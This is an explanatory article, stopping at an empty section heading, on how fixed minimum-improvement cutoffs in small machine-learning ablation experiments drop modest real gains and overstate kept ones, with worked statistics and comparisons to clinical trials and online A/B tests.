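# How minimum-improvement cutoffs bias which machine learning changes survive

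## How small experiments decide what goes into a large model

A minimum-improvement cutoff is a rule that rejects any proposed change to a machine learning system if its measured gain falls short of a fixed amount. The rule matters most in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a full training run costs too much to repeat for every idea. Teams test ideas on cheap runs instead, and the results are noisy, so luck partly determines which changes pass. The changes that pass tend to look better than they are, which statisticians call the winner's curse, while some changes with real but modest benefits fail. How many useful changes teams lose this way, and whether safety training loses more of them than other work, depends first on how the tests work.

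### From a baseline to a full-size run

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or a fragment of one, across a huge collection of text. The recipe for a training run covers the design of the network, the mixture of text, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers) and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Nobody can work out the best recipe by reasoning alone. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building SmolLM3, a small open model, gives the example that training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers seem like ideal training data.

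Teams start their experiments from a baseline, a recipe that already works, which they often borrow from someone else's published model. Hugging Face used the design of Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with one billion parameters. A researcher makes one change to the baseline, trains the changed version in a small run, and compares it with the original. Researchers call this experiment an ablation, even when the change adds or replaces something instead of removing it.

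Experiments are much smaller than the training runs they inform. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. Its standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on one machine with eight H100 processors. For some tests, the company trained the full-size model on only 100 billion tokens. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has a trillion parameters. Its developers could not run every ablation at that size, so they ran some on a 3-billion-parameter model.

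A team can compare two versions of a model by their loss, which measures how badly each one predicts text. Loss takes little compute to measure and is often reliable, but it is sometimes misleading. A model that trains on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one that trains on ordinary web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict, but the Wikipedia model may be no more capable. Hugging Face therefore also scored its models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

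If the changed version wins, the team adds the change to the recipe, which becomes the baseline that the next candidate has to beat. Hugging Face advises changing one thing at a time, because otherwise nobody can tell which change produced the gain. A team with spare compute can also remove each adopted change in turn to see whether it still helps. SmolLM3 went through more than 100 ablations.

In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts at small scale can be ruled out for large scale with confidence, while a change that helps needs longer tests before anyone should trust it. This advice is sensible for changes that really do hurt, but a single noisy comparison can make a helpful change look harmful. If a team rules out a helpful change at this stage, it won't run the longer tests that could correct the mistake.

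### True effects, measured effects and noise

A team wants to know the true effect of a change, which is the average gain it would show over unlimited repetitions of the same test. But the team usually has the resources to run only one or two tests. The gain in those tests, called the measured effect, is the true effect plus noise.

Some of the noise comes from training, because two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models if they start from different random values or see the text in a different order. This is called seed noise, after the "seed" number that starts a computer's random number generator. The test questions add more noise, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions one might ask. Hugging Face used at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark in its small tests, accepting the extra noise so that the tests would run faster.

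The standard error is the typical distance between the measured effect and the true one. Suppose a team compares two models on seven benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, and that on a fifth of the questions one model is right and the other wrong. For a single benchmark, the standard error of the difference in scores is about √(0.2/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. Averaging over seven benchmarks divides that by √7, giving about 0.5 points. If seed noise also moves the average score of any one run by 0.4 points, the seed noise in the difference between two runs is √2 × 0.4, or nearly 0.6 points. These two sources of noise are independent, so the total standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.8 points.

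A change with a true effect of half a point would then have a measured effect between −0.3 and +1.3 points in about two tests out of three. It would appear harmful in about one test out of four.

To halve the standard error, a team needs four times as many runs and four times as many questions. Extra questions take little compute where the benchmark has them (MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, contains about 14,000), but extra runs take much more. *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) warns against relying only on a statistical test over the questions. The current version of the guide, Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, explains that seed noise alone can produce a "statistically significant" difference between two models with identical settings.

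Repeating an experiment also doesn't fix an unfair comparison. The best learning rate usually depends on the rest of the recipe, so a new component worth having may look useless in every repetition if it runs at the baseline's learning rate. Google recommends tuning such settings separately for each version, which multiplies the number of runs again.

### Three ways to choose

Once the measurements are in, a team needs a rule. An improvement cutoff keeps a change if its measured effect is at least some fixed amount, say one point. A significance threshold keeps it if the measured effect exceeds a set multiple of its standard error, often about two. The remaining option is to test K candidates and keep whichever scores highest. The rules can disagree even on four invented candidates:

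| Candidate | Measured effect | Standard error | Cutoff of 1.0 | Threshold of 2 standard errors | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | 0.8 | keep | drop | drop |
| B | +0.7 | 0.2 | drop | keep | drop |
| C | +2.0 | 0.8 | keep | keep | keep |
| D | +0.3 | 0.8 | drop | drop | drop |

Candidate B's gain is small but almost certainly real. More testing allows smaller gains to pass a significance threshold, but B would probably still fail a one-point improvement cutoff after a thousand repetitions, because the cutoff does not account for how precise the measurement is. Candidate A passes the cutoff for the same reason, although its gain could easily be luck.

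Taking the best of K candidates always produces a winner, even if no candidate is an improvement. If a team independently tests ten changes that do nothing, and each measured gain has a standard error of 0.8 points, the best of them will show a gain of about 1.2 points on average. In practice many candidates share one baseline run, so if that run goes unusually well by chance, every candidate looks worse.

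### What developers say about their rules

Hugging Face's playbook calls a change "derisked" when a test shows that it either improves the capabilities the team cares about or brings another benefit, such as faster operation or more stable training, without hurting performance beyond the team's "acceptable limits". The playbook sets no minimum gain and puts no number on those limits. Taken literally, it accepts any demonstrated improvement, which is closer to a significance threshold than to an improvement cutoff. The acceptable limits apply to changes made for reasons other than a higher score, and noise can lead a team to reject those too. With a standard error of 0.8 points, a change that does no harm will appear to lower the score by more than a point in about one test in ten.

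Google's guide recommends adopting a change if it beats the baseline after the team has accounted, as best it can, for seed noise in both results. It advises against requiring complete certainty, but the gain must outweigh any complexity the change adds.

In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, which he wrote for newcomers to the field while at OpenAI, John Schulman (2020) says that a method that gives a 10% improvement had better take two lines of code, whereas one that gives 50% can take ten. This is an improvement cutoff that rises with the complexity of the method. The numbers are only illustrative, and Schulman is discussing which methods other researchers will bother to use. He also sees value in small gains, pointing out that the celebrated 2012 paper on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, contained no radically new component and got its startling result by combining many small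 improvements.

The frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models, describe the process without such figures. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Google's Jeff Dean said that it helps to vet 100,000 ideas on a problem at a thousandth of full scale, then scale up those that "seem promising". Ideas that work at small scale go through medium and then larger experiments before they enter the final recipe. In a 2026 conversation transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean similarly said that many people run small experiments and present the results, and that the team may suggest combining a promising one with something else. At Anthropic, Ted Moskovitz leads a group that studies how to turn compute into better models. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the group's experiments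 reduce uncertainty for the people who decide on the big runs before they commit the compute.

None of these accounts states a minimum gain or describes a single rule for every change. The uniform hard cutoff is therefore a model of practice, not a documented fact about any frontier laboratory. The model is still useful because a team that scales up whatever looks promising is applying some cutoff, even if it varies by person and from week to week.

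The effect of a minimum-improvement cutoff depends on how large gains usually are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave rough estimates in a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the research institute Epoch AI repeats them in its study of algorithmic progress. He measured gains in compute, so a 2x gain means that a model can reach the same loss with half the compute. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds such gains, frequently small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. If the gains multiply, four small ones roughly equal a medium one, and thirteen roughly equal a very large one. A laboratory that required a gain of at least 1.5x would reject the most common kind. These estimates also cover only the gains that companies noticed, and smaller ones may be even more common.

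### Why a team might be strict anyway

Compute is the most obvious reason. Ablations for SmolLM3 used 115,200 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one processor working for one hour), or 161,280 with debugging and a restart, compared with 276,480 for the main run. A standard small ablation took nearly 300. Running a hundred of those four times each instead of once would add about 86,000 GPU hours, almost a third of the main run, and would at most halve the seed noise. Larger companies have bigger budgets but also more changes to test. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. If Dean's "scale" means compute, testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale would use as much compute as a hundred full-size runs.

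The largest experiments are run only once, or "N = 1", as Dean's colleague Noam Shazeer told Patel. When one goes wrong, the researchers have to examine it to work out why. Hugging Face had to restart its main run after a trillion tokens. Every doubtful change in the recipe adds another possible cause to check when a run like that goes wrong.

Some minimum gain would be justified even if measurement were perfect, because changes add complexity. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3* summarises an interview in which Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pretraining for that Google model, describes "a certain budget of complexity". His team often prefers a simpler version of an idea to the best-performing one. About 150 to 200 people work on Gemini's pretraining day to day, and all of them have to work with whatever is added. A gain of a fifth of a point isn't worth having if it slows down every later experiment.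 Changes also interact. Two that each help alone may fix the same problem, so the second adds little once the first is in place, and a gain that was tiny to begin with could disappear.

Most ideas also do not work. Shazeer's offhand estimate was that a brilliant researcher's idea that seems certain to succeed has a 2% chance of working. At that rate, 20 of every 1,000 ideas work. Suppose those 20 add one point each, the other 980 do nothing, and each idea is tested once with a standard error of 0.8 points. A cutoff of one point lets through about 10 of the good ideas and about 100 of the worthless ones. Raising the cutoff to two points lets through only about 6 worthless ideas, but also only about 2 good ones. The other 18 good ideas are wrongly dropped changes, meaning real improvements that failed the test.

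Instead of raising the cutoff, the team could keep it at one point and retest the 110 or so ideas that pass. About 5 good ideas and 11 worthless ones would remain. That is more than twice as many good ideas as the two-point cutoff leaves, and a better ratio of good to worthless, for about 11% more testing. Dean's progression from small to medium to large runs already includes such repeat tests, although each takes more compute than the one before, and these estimates hold only if a gain at one size carries over to the next.

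## What a cutoff does to measured effects: a worked example

A cutoff admits some worthless changes and drops some good ones. It also inflates the measured gains of the changes it keeps. If the noise is normally distributed, there is an exact formula for the inflation. Most of the calculations use an invented laboratory that keeps a change if its measured gain is at least 2 points, where each measurement has a standard error of 1 point.

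### The average gain of the changes that pass

Call the true effect of a change δ, the standard error e and the cutoff c. The measured effect is δ + e·u, where u is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The change passes if δ + e·u is at least c, so u has to be at least

z = (c − δ) / e

This z is how far noise must raise the measured effect for the change to pass, in standard errors. A change whose true effect is above the cutoff has a negative z, and it passes unless noise pulls its measured effect below the cutoff.

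Write φ(u) for the height of the bell curve at u, and Φ(u) for the area under the curve to the left of u. The chance of passing is the area to the right of z, or 1 − Φ(z). To get the average u among the draws that pass, integrate u·φ(u) from z to infinity and divide by that area. The slope of the bell curve at u happens to be −u·φ(u), so the integral is just φ(z). The average measured effect of a change that passes is therefore

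δ + e · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

The second term is the winner's curse, and it is always positive.

A change with a true effect of 1 point passes only if its measured gain exceeds that effect by at least one standard error, so z = 1. It passes 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of 1 + 0.242/0.159, or about 2.5 points, which is an exaggeration ratio of 2.5. A change with a true effect of 3 points has z = −1. It passes 84% of the time, with an average measured gain of about 3.3 points and a ratio of 1.1. A change with no true effect passes 2.3% of the time, with an average measured gain of 2.4 points, so it looks almost the same as a 1-point change that passed.

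These inflated figures can also make the next experiment too small. The number of runs needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. If the laboratory plans a follow-up test for a gain of 2.5 points and the true gain is 1, it needs more than six times as many runs as it planned. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, give a medical example in which a pilot study of 200 people shows a survival benefit of 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. If the researchers use that estimate to choose the size of the main trial and the true benefit is 1 point, they need 16 times as many patients as they calculated.

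### One hundred candidates

Suppose the laboratory tests 100 changes, of which 90 do nothing, 8 add 1 point and 2 add 3 points. Assume that each change is worth the same whatever else the team has adopted, so that together they would add 14 points. Real changes often overlap, so this assumption tends to overstate their combined gain. The table shows averages over many repetitions of the whole exercise.

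| True effect | Candidates | Chance of passing | Number kept | Average measured gain if kept | Total measured gain | Total true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 2.3% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 15.9% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 84.1% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| All | 100 | | 5.0 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 6.3 |

The laboratory keeps about five changes, of which two are worthless. The measured gains of all the kept changes sum to 13.6 points, but their true gains sum to 6.3. Two thirds of this overstatement comes from the worthless changes, and most of the rest comes from the 1-point changes.

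The laboratory also loses 7.7 of the 14 available points, with 6.7 coming from 1-point changes that failed the cutoff and only 1.0 from the 3-point changes.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two problems for an experimenter who tries to pick the best of several options, overstating the gains and losing some of them. The overstatement is the winner's measured value minus its true value. The regret is the best option's true value minus the winner's true value. The overstatement minus the regret is therefore the winner's measured value minus the best option's true value. The same arithmetic works for the laboratory's totals. Its overstatement is 7.3 points and its regret is 7.7, so its measured total of 13.6 is within half a point of the 14 available. A manager who knew that about 14 points were available would wrongly conclude that the team had found nearly all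 of them.

A correction that helps with one problem may not help with the other. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the raw averages worked best for choosing an option, but forecasts of the winner's performance needed a correction unless the options were far apart. Corrections that remove bias also tend to make an estimate more variable, so a manager may be unable to tell whether the winner beats the existing version. For the laboratory, an unbiased forecast of 6.3 points would be an improvement, but it would not recover any of the dropped changes.

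Testing more candidates doesn't remove the overstatement. With 1,000 candidates in the same proportions, the measured gains would sum to 136 points and the true gains to 63. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about Netflix, which runs thousands of online experiments a year. The bias shrinks as each experiment collects more data, but running more experiments of the same size only makes the biased estimate more precise.

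Their remedy is to choose the winner on one part of the data and measure its gain on the rest. This leaves a small bias in the other direction, because less data is available for choosing the winner. The laboratory could do something similar by rerunning its five surviving changes, with fresh noise in both the changed model and the baseline. The new measurements would sum to about 6.3 points on average, provided the laboratory doesn't apply the cutoff again.

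### Better measurement under each rule

So far the improvement cutoff and the significance threshold have been the same rule, because 2 points is also two standard errors. They differ once the laboratory measures more precisely. If it runs every test four times, the standard error halves to 0.5 points. The significance threshold then falls to 1 point, while a fixed improvement cutoff stays at 2.

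| | One test each, cutoff 2 | Four tests each, cutoff stays at 2 | Four tests each, threshold falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worthless change passes | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Chance that a 1-point change passes | 16% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Chance that a 3-point change passes | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Number kept | 5.0 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Total measured gain | 13.6 | 6.3 | 14.0 |
| Total true gain | 6.3 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

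Under the fixed cutoff, the 1-point change now passes only if noise raises its measured effect by at least two standard errors instead of one, so its chance of passing drops from 16% to 2.3%. The laboratory's total true gain has fallen slightly even though it quadrupled its compute. But worthless changes almost never pass any more, and the measured total gain is close to the true total.

The formula for z implies that a change whose true effect is below the cutoff can pass only because of noise. Better measurement therefore makes it less likely to pass, and with perfect measurement it never passes. If the true effect is exactly at the cutoff, the change passes half the time at any level of precision. A team that wants to keep more modest improvements therefore has to lower the cutoff as well as measure better.

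Under the significance threshold, the 1-point change's chance of passing rises to 50%, and more runs would bring it close to 100%. But about two of the 90 worthless changes also pass, no matter how many runs the team does. With enough runs, gains too small to be worth the trouble would pass as well.

Extra compute could also go to new ideas. If the laboratory had another 300 candidates of the same quality, it could test all 400 once each for the same compute and keep about 25 points of true gain, compared with 10 from testing 100 candidates four times each. It would also adopt 20 changes instead of 8, but 8 of the 20 would be worthless. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, found that a few large experiments are best if most of the total gain comes from typical ideas, and many small ones are best if it comes from rare large successes. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and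 colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, found that, ignoring costs, Netflix would gain by running far more tests with far fewer users each, even without unusually large successes. Both results assume that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

### Wrong signs, exaggerated sizes and intervals that miss

Statisticians traditionally describe a test by its power, the chance that a real effect of a given size reaches significance. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, argued that researchers should also ask how misleading a significant result is likely to be, and proposed two measures. The Type S (for "sign") error rate is the chance that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. The Type M (for "magnitude") error, or exaggeration ratio, is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true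 effect.

A researcher needs a realistic guess at the true effect to calculate the exaggeration ratio or the chance of a wrong sign. The guess must come from outside evidence, because the study's own estimate may be inflated. The researcher then works out what identical studies would find if the guess were right. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, the power is 80%, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 and a wrong sign is almost impossible. If the true effect is one standard error, as for the laboratory's 1-point changes, the power is only 17%. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

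One of their examples is a study of 2,972 Americans, in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 and was statistically significant. But most known influences on the sex ratio shift it by about a point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the difference about eightfold. If it were 0.3 points, the sign would be wrong about 40% of the time and the exaggeration would be about 25-fold.

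The laboratory never adopts a change that measures as harmful, so its wrong-sign errors are harmful changes that measure as improvements. A change that truly lowers the score by half a point passes the 2-point cutoff about 0.6% of the time, and when it passes, it appears to add 2.3 points. Any one harmful change is unlikely to pass, but a laboratory that keeps testing them will eventually adopt some.

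Simulations had suggested that exaggeration gets worse as power falls. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved this for any unbiased estimate with normal noise. The relative overstatement depends only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error. As that ratio rises, power rises and the overstatement falls. Lu, Qiu and Deng, in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*, derived an exact formula for the two-sided case that Gelman and Carlin had simulated. For clinical trials, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9 at 13% power.

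Van Zwet and Cator also proved that the overstatement grows as the threshold rises. They warn that demanding stronger significance to make science more reliable could therefore backfire. If the laboratory raises its cutoff to 3 points, the exaggeration ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.4 for a 1-point change and from 1.1 to 1.3 for a 3-point change. Across all surviving changes, however, the ratio of measured to true gain falls from 2.2 to 1.5, because hardly any worthless changes remain. A strict cutoff can therefore make a team's total more believable even though it exaggerates each real gain more. The higher cutoff also halves the laboratory's true gain, from 6.3 points to 3.2.

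The cutoff also makes confidence intervals less reliable. A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured effect to 1.96 above it, and over all experiments it contains the true effect 95% of the time. Van Zwet and Cator proved that among significant results it does so less than 95% of the time whenever the power is below 50%. In the laboratory, the interval contains the true effect for 84% of the 1-point changes that pass and 97% of the 3-point changes that pass. It never does for worthless changes that pass, because their true effect is 0 and an interval around a measured gain of 2 or more lies entirely above 0. Across all the changes that pass, only a little over half of the 95% intervals contain the true effect.

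### Misused results or a flawed test

Some critics reply that none of this is the fault of significance testing. In the blog post *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2022) considers a test of whether an average exceeds 150, with a standard error of 1 and an observed value of 152. She argues that a careful analyst would report a lower bound, for instance that the average is above 150 with 97.5% confidence or above 150.5 with 93%, rather than claim that the true average is 152.

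On this reading, low power is not a problem. If the test would rarely reach significance when the true average is only 150.5, then a significant result is good evidence that the average is higher. If background knowledge rules out an average above 150.5, Mayo argues, one should suspect that the test's assumptions failed, perhaps because somebody ran many tests and reported the best.

In the comments below the post, Van Zwet accepted Mayo's point about what a significant result supports, but said that his theorem with Cator concerns the average ratio of the estimated effect to the true effect among significant results. That average exceeds 1 whatever the true effect is, even when it is unknown.

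If the laboratory followed Mayo's advice and recorded the lower end of each 95% interval instead of the measured gain, its five survivors would total about 3.8 points, well below their true 6.3. The two worthless changes would still have lower bounds above zero. Mayo would treat this as a case of multiple testing, since the laboratory ran 90 tests on changes that do nothing, and would want a correction before anyone interpreted the results. That is a fair defence of significance tests, but an improvement cutoff compares the measured gain itself with a fixed number, so applying one requires using the raw figure in the way Mayo warns against. Reporting the lower bounds also wouldn't bring back the changes that failed the cutoff.

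In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), the psychologist Daniël Lakens objects to both error measures. He calls the Type S error conceptually incoherent. In his view, it only removes the possibility that an effect is exactly zero, and the resulting probabilities are ones statisticians already calculate under other names. To explain inflated effects, he would rather teach the critical effect size, the smallest measured effect that can reach significance. It is about 2 points for the laboratory, so anyone who believes that most useful changes add about 1 point can see that the measured effects of the surviving changes are too high.

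*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (Lakens et al., 2026) recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. Suppose the laboratory wants evidence that a change adds at least half a point. With a 5% error rate, the measured gain would have to exceed half a point by 1.64 standard errors, which puts the bar at about 2.1 points with one test and 1.3 points with four. The 1-point change's chance of passing rises from 13% with one test to 26% with four. Unlike a fixed cutoff on the measured effect, this kind of rule can require a worthwhile gain without penalizing more precise measurement.

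In a reply below Lakens's post, Gelman still recommended that researchers regularly use Type S and Type M calculations, though he rarely uses them in his own applied work because he rarely selects results by their significance. He and Lakens disagree about which calculation serves researchers best. Lakens accepts that selecting significant results inflates effects, and a laboratory with a cutoff selects results all the time.

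### Shrinkage

The laboratory can correct a measured gain by using what it knows about other changes. Suppose the true effects of comparable changes follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. If a new change has a measured effect x, the best estimate of its true effect is

μ + w · (x − μ), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate falls between x and the average, and it is closer to the average when the measurement is noisier. With μ = 0, s = 0.5 and e = 1, the weight is 0.2, and a measured gain of 2 points shrinks to 0.4. If four times as much testing halves e, the weight rises to 0.5 and the same measured gain shrinks only to 1 point.

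Van Zwet and Cator argue that shrinkage is necessary to reduce bias in selected results, although it is usually seen as accepting some bias in return for less variance. In their model, as the threshold rises, the bias of the raw estimates keeps growing while the bias of the shrunk estimates disappears.

A bell curve poorly describes the true effects of the laboratory's 100 candidates, because 90 do nothing, 8 add 1 point and 2 add 3 points. The correct estimate weighs these three possibilities directly. For a change with a measured gain of exactly 2, the height of the measurement-noise curve is 0.054 if the true effect is 0, and 0.242 if it is 1 or 3. Multiplying these heights by the 90, 8 and 2 candidates gives weights of about 4.9, 1.9 and 0.5. The change therefore has a 67% chance of doing nothing, a 27% chance of adding 1 point and a 7% chance of adding 3 (the figures are rounded). Its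 expected true gain is about 0.47 points. The next table compares this method with the bell-curve formula, using the candidates' actual mean of 0.14 and variance of 0.24.

| Measured gain | Estimate from the bell-curve formula | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The formula is about right at 2 points but removes most of the gain from the best changes. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes the same danger in online experiments. Data from Bing, Facebook and eBay suggest that true effects are "fat-tailed": most changes do very little and a few do a great deal. Estimates should then shrink small measured gains heavily and very large ones hardly at all. With the correct estimates, the estimated gains of the laboratory's surviving changes would total 6.3 points on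 average, matching their true gain.

A real team has to estimate μ and s from its past experiments. The variance of the measured effects is the variance of the true effects plus that of the noise. The laboratory would therefore see a variance of about 1.24 across its 100 results and subtract the noise variance of 1, leaving 0.24 for the true effects. That estimate would have an uncertainty of roughly 0.2, so even 100 experiments give only a rough idea of the right amount of shrinkage. The team must also keep the results of the changes it dropped, because an average over survivors alone is inflated. Gelman and colleagues consider it uncontroversial to use a large record of past experiments with the same design as a guide to the next effect. They trust published estimates much less, since journals favour significant results.

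### The cutoff that maximises expected gain

If the team's only aim is the largest total true gain, it should keep a change whenever the shrunk estimate is above zero. Setting μ + w·(x − μ) equal to zero and solving for x gives the best cutoff when true effects follow a bell curve:

−μ · e² / s²

Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, derived the same formula another way. They wrote the expected loss as a function of the cutoff, differentiated it and showed that it has a single minimum.

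If the average effect of the candidates is zero (μ = 0), the best cutoff is zero however noisy the measurement. Many of the changes adopted will do harm, but a positive measurement makes a benefit more likely than a harm of the same size, so the gains outweigh the losses on average. If the average candidate is harmful, the cutoff should be above zero and should rise with noise. With μ = −0.5, s = 0.5 and e = 1, only 16% of candidates would help at all, and the best cutoff is 2 points. Averaging four tests of each candidate would lower the best cutoff to half a point, and a 2-point cutoff would then be much too strict.

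None of the original 100 candidates does any harm. With no cost to adoption, the best policy would be to skip the tests, adopt all 100 and collect the 14 points. No real team would do this, because of the complexity that each change adds. Call the cost of adopting one change k, in the same points as the gains. The team should then keep a change when the shrunk estimate exceeds k, and under the bell curve the cutoff becomes

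k + (k − μ) · e² / s²

With perfect measurement, e is zero and the best cutoff is k, the smallest true gain that justifies adopting a change. A fixed minimum gain of k is therefore the right rule when noise is negligible. For the 100 candidates, a measured gain of 2 points means an expected true gain of 0.47 points, so the 2-point cutoff is correct if k is about 0.47. If k is 0.1, the best cutoff is about 0.7 points.

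A modest cost can change the answer a lot. Take another 100 candidates whose true effects follow a bell curve with μ = 0 and s = 0.5, measured with a standard error of 1:

| Cutoff | Changes kept | Total true gain | Gain after a cost of 0.2 per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 8.9 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 19 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

If adopting a change carries no penalty, a team that uses a cutoff of 2 misses 80% of the attainable gain. If each adoption carries a penalty of 0.2 points, the best cutoff is 1, and a cutoff of zero leaves the team worse off than doing nothing.

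Several companies have made such estimates for A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. They usually express the cutoff as a p-value, the chance that a change with no effect would measure at least as well, and many adopt a change only if p is below 0.05. From eBay's tests in 2016, Goldberg and Johndrow estimated that the average change lowered revenue by 0.02%, with a typical standard error of 0.3%. The best cutoff, ignoring costs, was a measured gain of 0.04%, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.45. For one Netflix programme, Sudijono and colleagues also found that the best p-value cutoff was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In their simulations, the 0.05 rule could lose nearly 80% of the possible returns. Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues (2021) likewise judged the 0.05 rule far from optimal for Amazon's supply chain, and argued that the company should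 set its rule from data.

Sudijono and colleagues then asked what would make the 0.05 rule correct at Netflix. It would be correct if adopting a change cost about nine times the average effect, which they roughly equate to a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. They consider a cost this high realistic for some ideas but not others. The rule would also be correct if Netflix were extremely averse to harm, counting losses about 60 times as much as gains.

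At Bing, a much smaller burden from adopting changes justifies a strict cutoff. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that if adoption were no burden, the company should accept any measured gain above 0.47 standard errors. If the burden is equivalent to a 0.01% loss in quality, which is less than half the standard error of a typical test, the best threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. It rises so much because the distribution of effects has fat tails. Most changes do almost nothing, so a small measured gain is nearly always luck and doesn't justify even a small burden. Multiplying the burden by five raises the threshold only to 3.61, because very large measured gains are probably real. The case for a strict cutoff is therefore stronger where a few changes provide most of the benefit than where the benefit is spread over many modest ones.

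Goldberg and Johndrow suggest that strict thresholds also persist because teams often adjust and retest a failed idea until some version passes. A worthless idea that gets five independent tries passes at least once about 11% of the time with a cutoff of 2 standard errors, and 97% of the time with a cutoff of zero.

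## Clinical trials and online experiments: moderate effects under strict rules

Medical researchers were losing modest improvements to strict rules long before language models existed. In a randomised trial, they give a treatment to randomly chosen patients, withhold it from the others, and usually recommend it only if the difference in outcomes is statistically significant. Web companies test product changes on users in much the same way. Researchers in both fields know that such rules discard real benefits. Medical researchers have responded mainly by running larger trials, while some web companies have tested more ideas and loosened the rule.

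### Why medicine wanted very large trials

In 1984 Salim Yusuf, Rory Collins and Richard Peto argued that medicine needed some trials that were much larger, and much simpler, than usual. Sackett (2004), in *Large, Simple Trials*, summarises their reasoning. If a drug had an overwhelming effect on a major fatal disease, doctors would have noticed long ago without a trial. Patients with such a disease also die in several different ways, and one drug is unlikely to prevent them all. Researchers should therefore look for moderate benefits, such as a 25% reduction in deaths. A committee of Britain's Medical Research Council similarly argued in *The size of clinical trials in cancer research* (1989) that doctors already had considerable experience with the cancer treatments in question, so any whose value was still in doubt had moderate benefits at best.

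Moderate benefits matter when many people can have them. Sackett imagines a million women with coronary heart disease, a tenth of whom will die within five years. A treatment that cuts deaths by a quarter would save 25,000 of them. Researchers would need a trial of about 10,000 women to demonstrate this benefit convincingly, with a p-value of about 0.001, but most trials have had dozens or hundreds of patients.

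Suppose the trial has 500 women instead, 250 in each group. The real difference in deaths is 2.5 percentage points (10% against 7.5%), and the standard error is also about 2.5 points. Like the invented laboratory's 1-point changes, the treatment has a true effect of about one standard error, so it reaches significance at the usual 5% level only about 17% of the time. (Sackett puts the chance of failure above 90%, which fits a stricter threshold.) To reach significance, the trial has to show deaths roughly halved, which is about twice the real benefit.

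A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials, established that long-term beta-blocker treatment after a heart attack reduces deaths by 22%. Yusuf and his colleagues found that 21 of the 24 individual trials had been too small to detect a reduction of that size.

Freiman and colleagues (1978), in *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, re-examined 71 trials that had found no significant benefit. According to Moher (1994), in *Statistical power sample size and their reporting in RCTs*, they drew these from 300 simple two-group trials in 20 journals. In 67 of the 71, the risk of missing a real improvement of 25% was more than one in ten. In 50, the risk of missing a 50% improvement was also more than one in ten. The survey shows that most of these trials could not rule out a worthwhile benefit, though it doesn't show that the treatments worked.

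Yusuf, Collins and Peto wanted to make each patient cheaper to study, so that researchers could afford to enroll many more without relaxing the standard of evidence. Death is easy to count, which keeps follow-up simple. They also expected a treatment's effect to differ between patients in size but not in direction, so a large trial could skip elaborate measurements at the start.

### Streptokinase and aspirin

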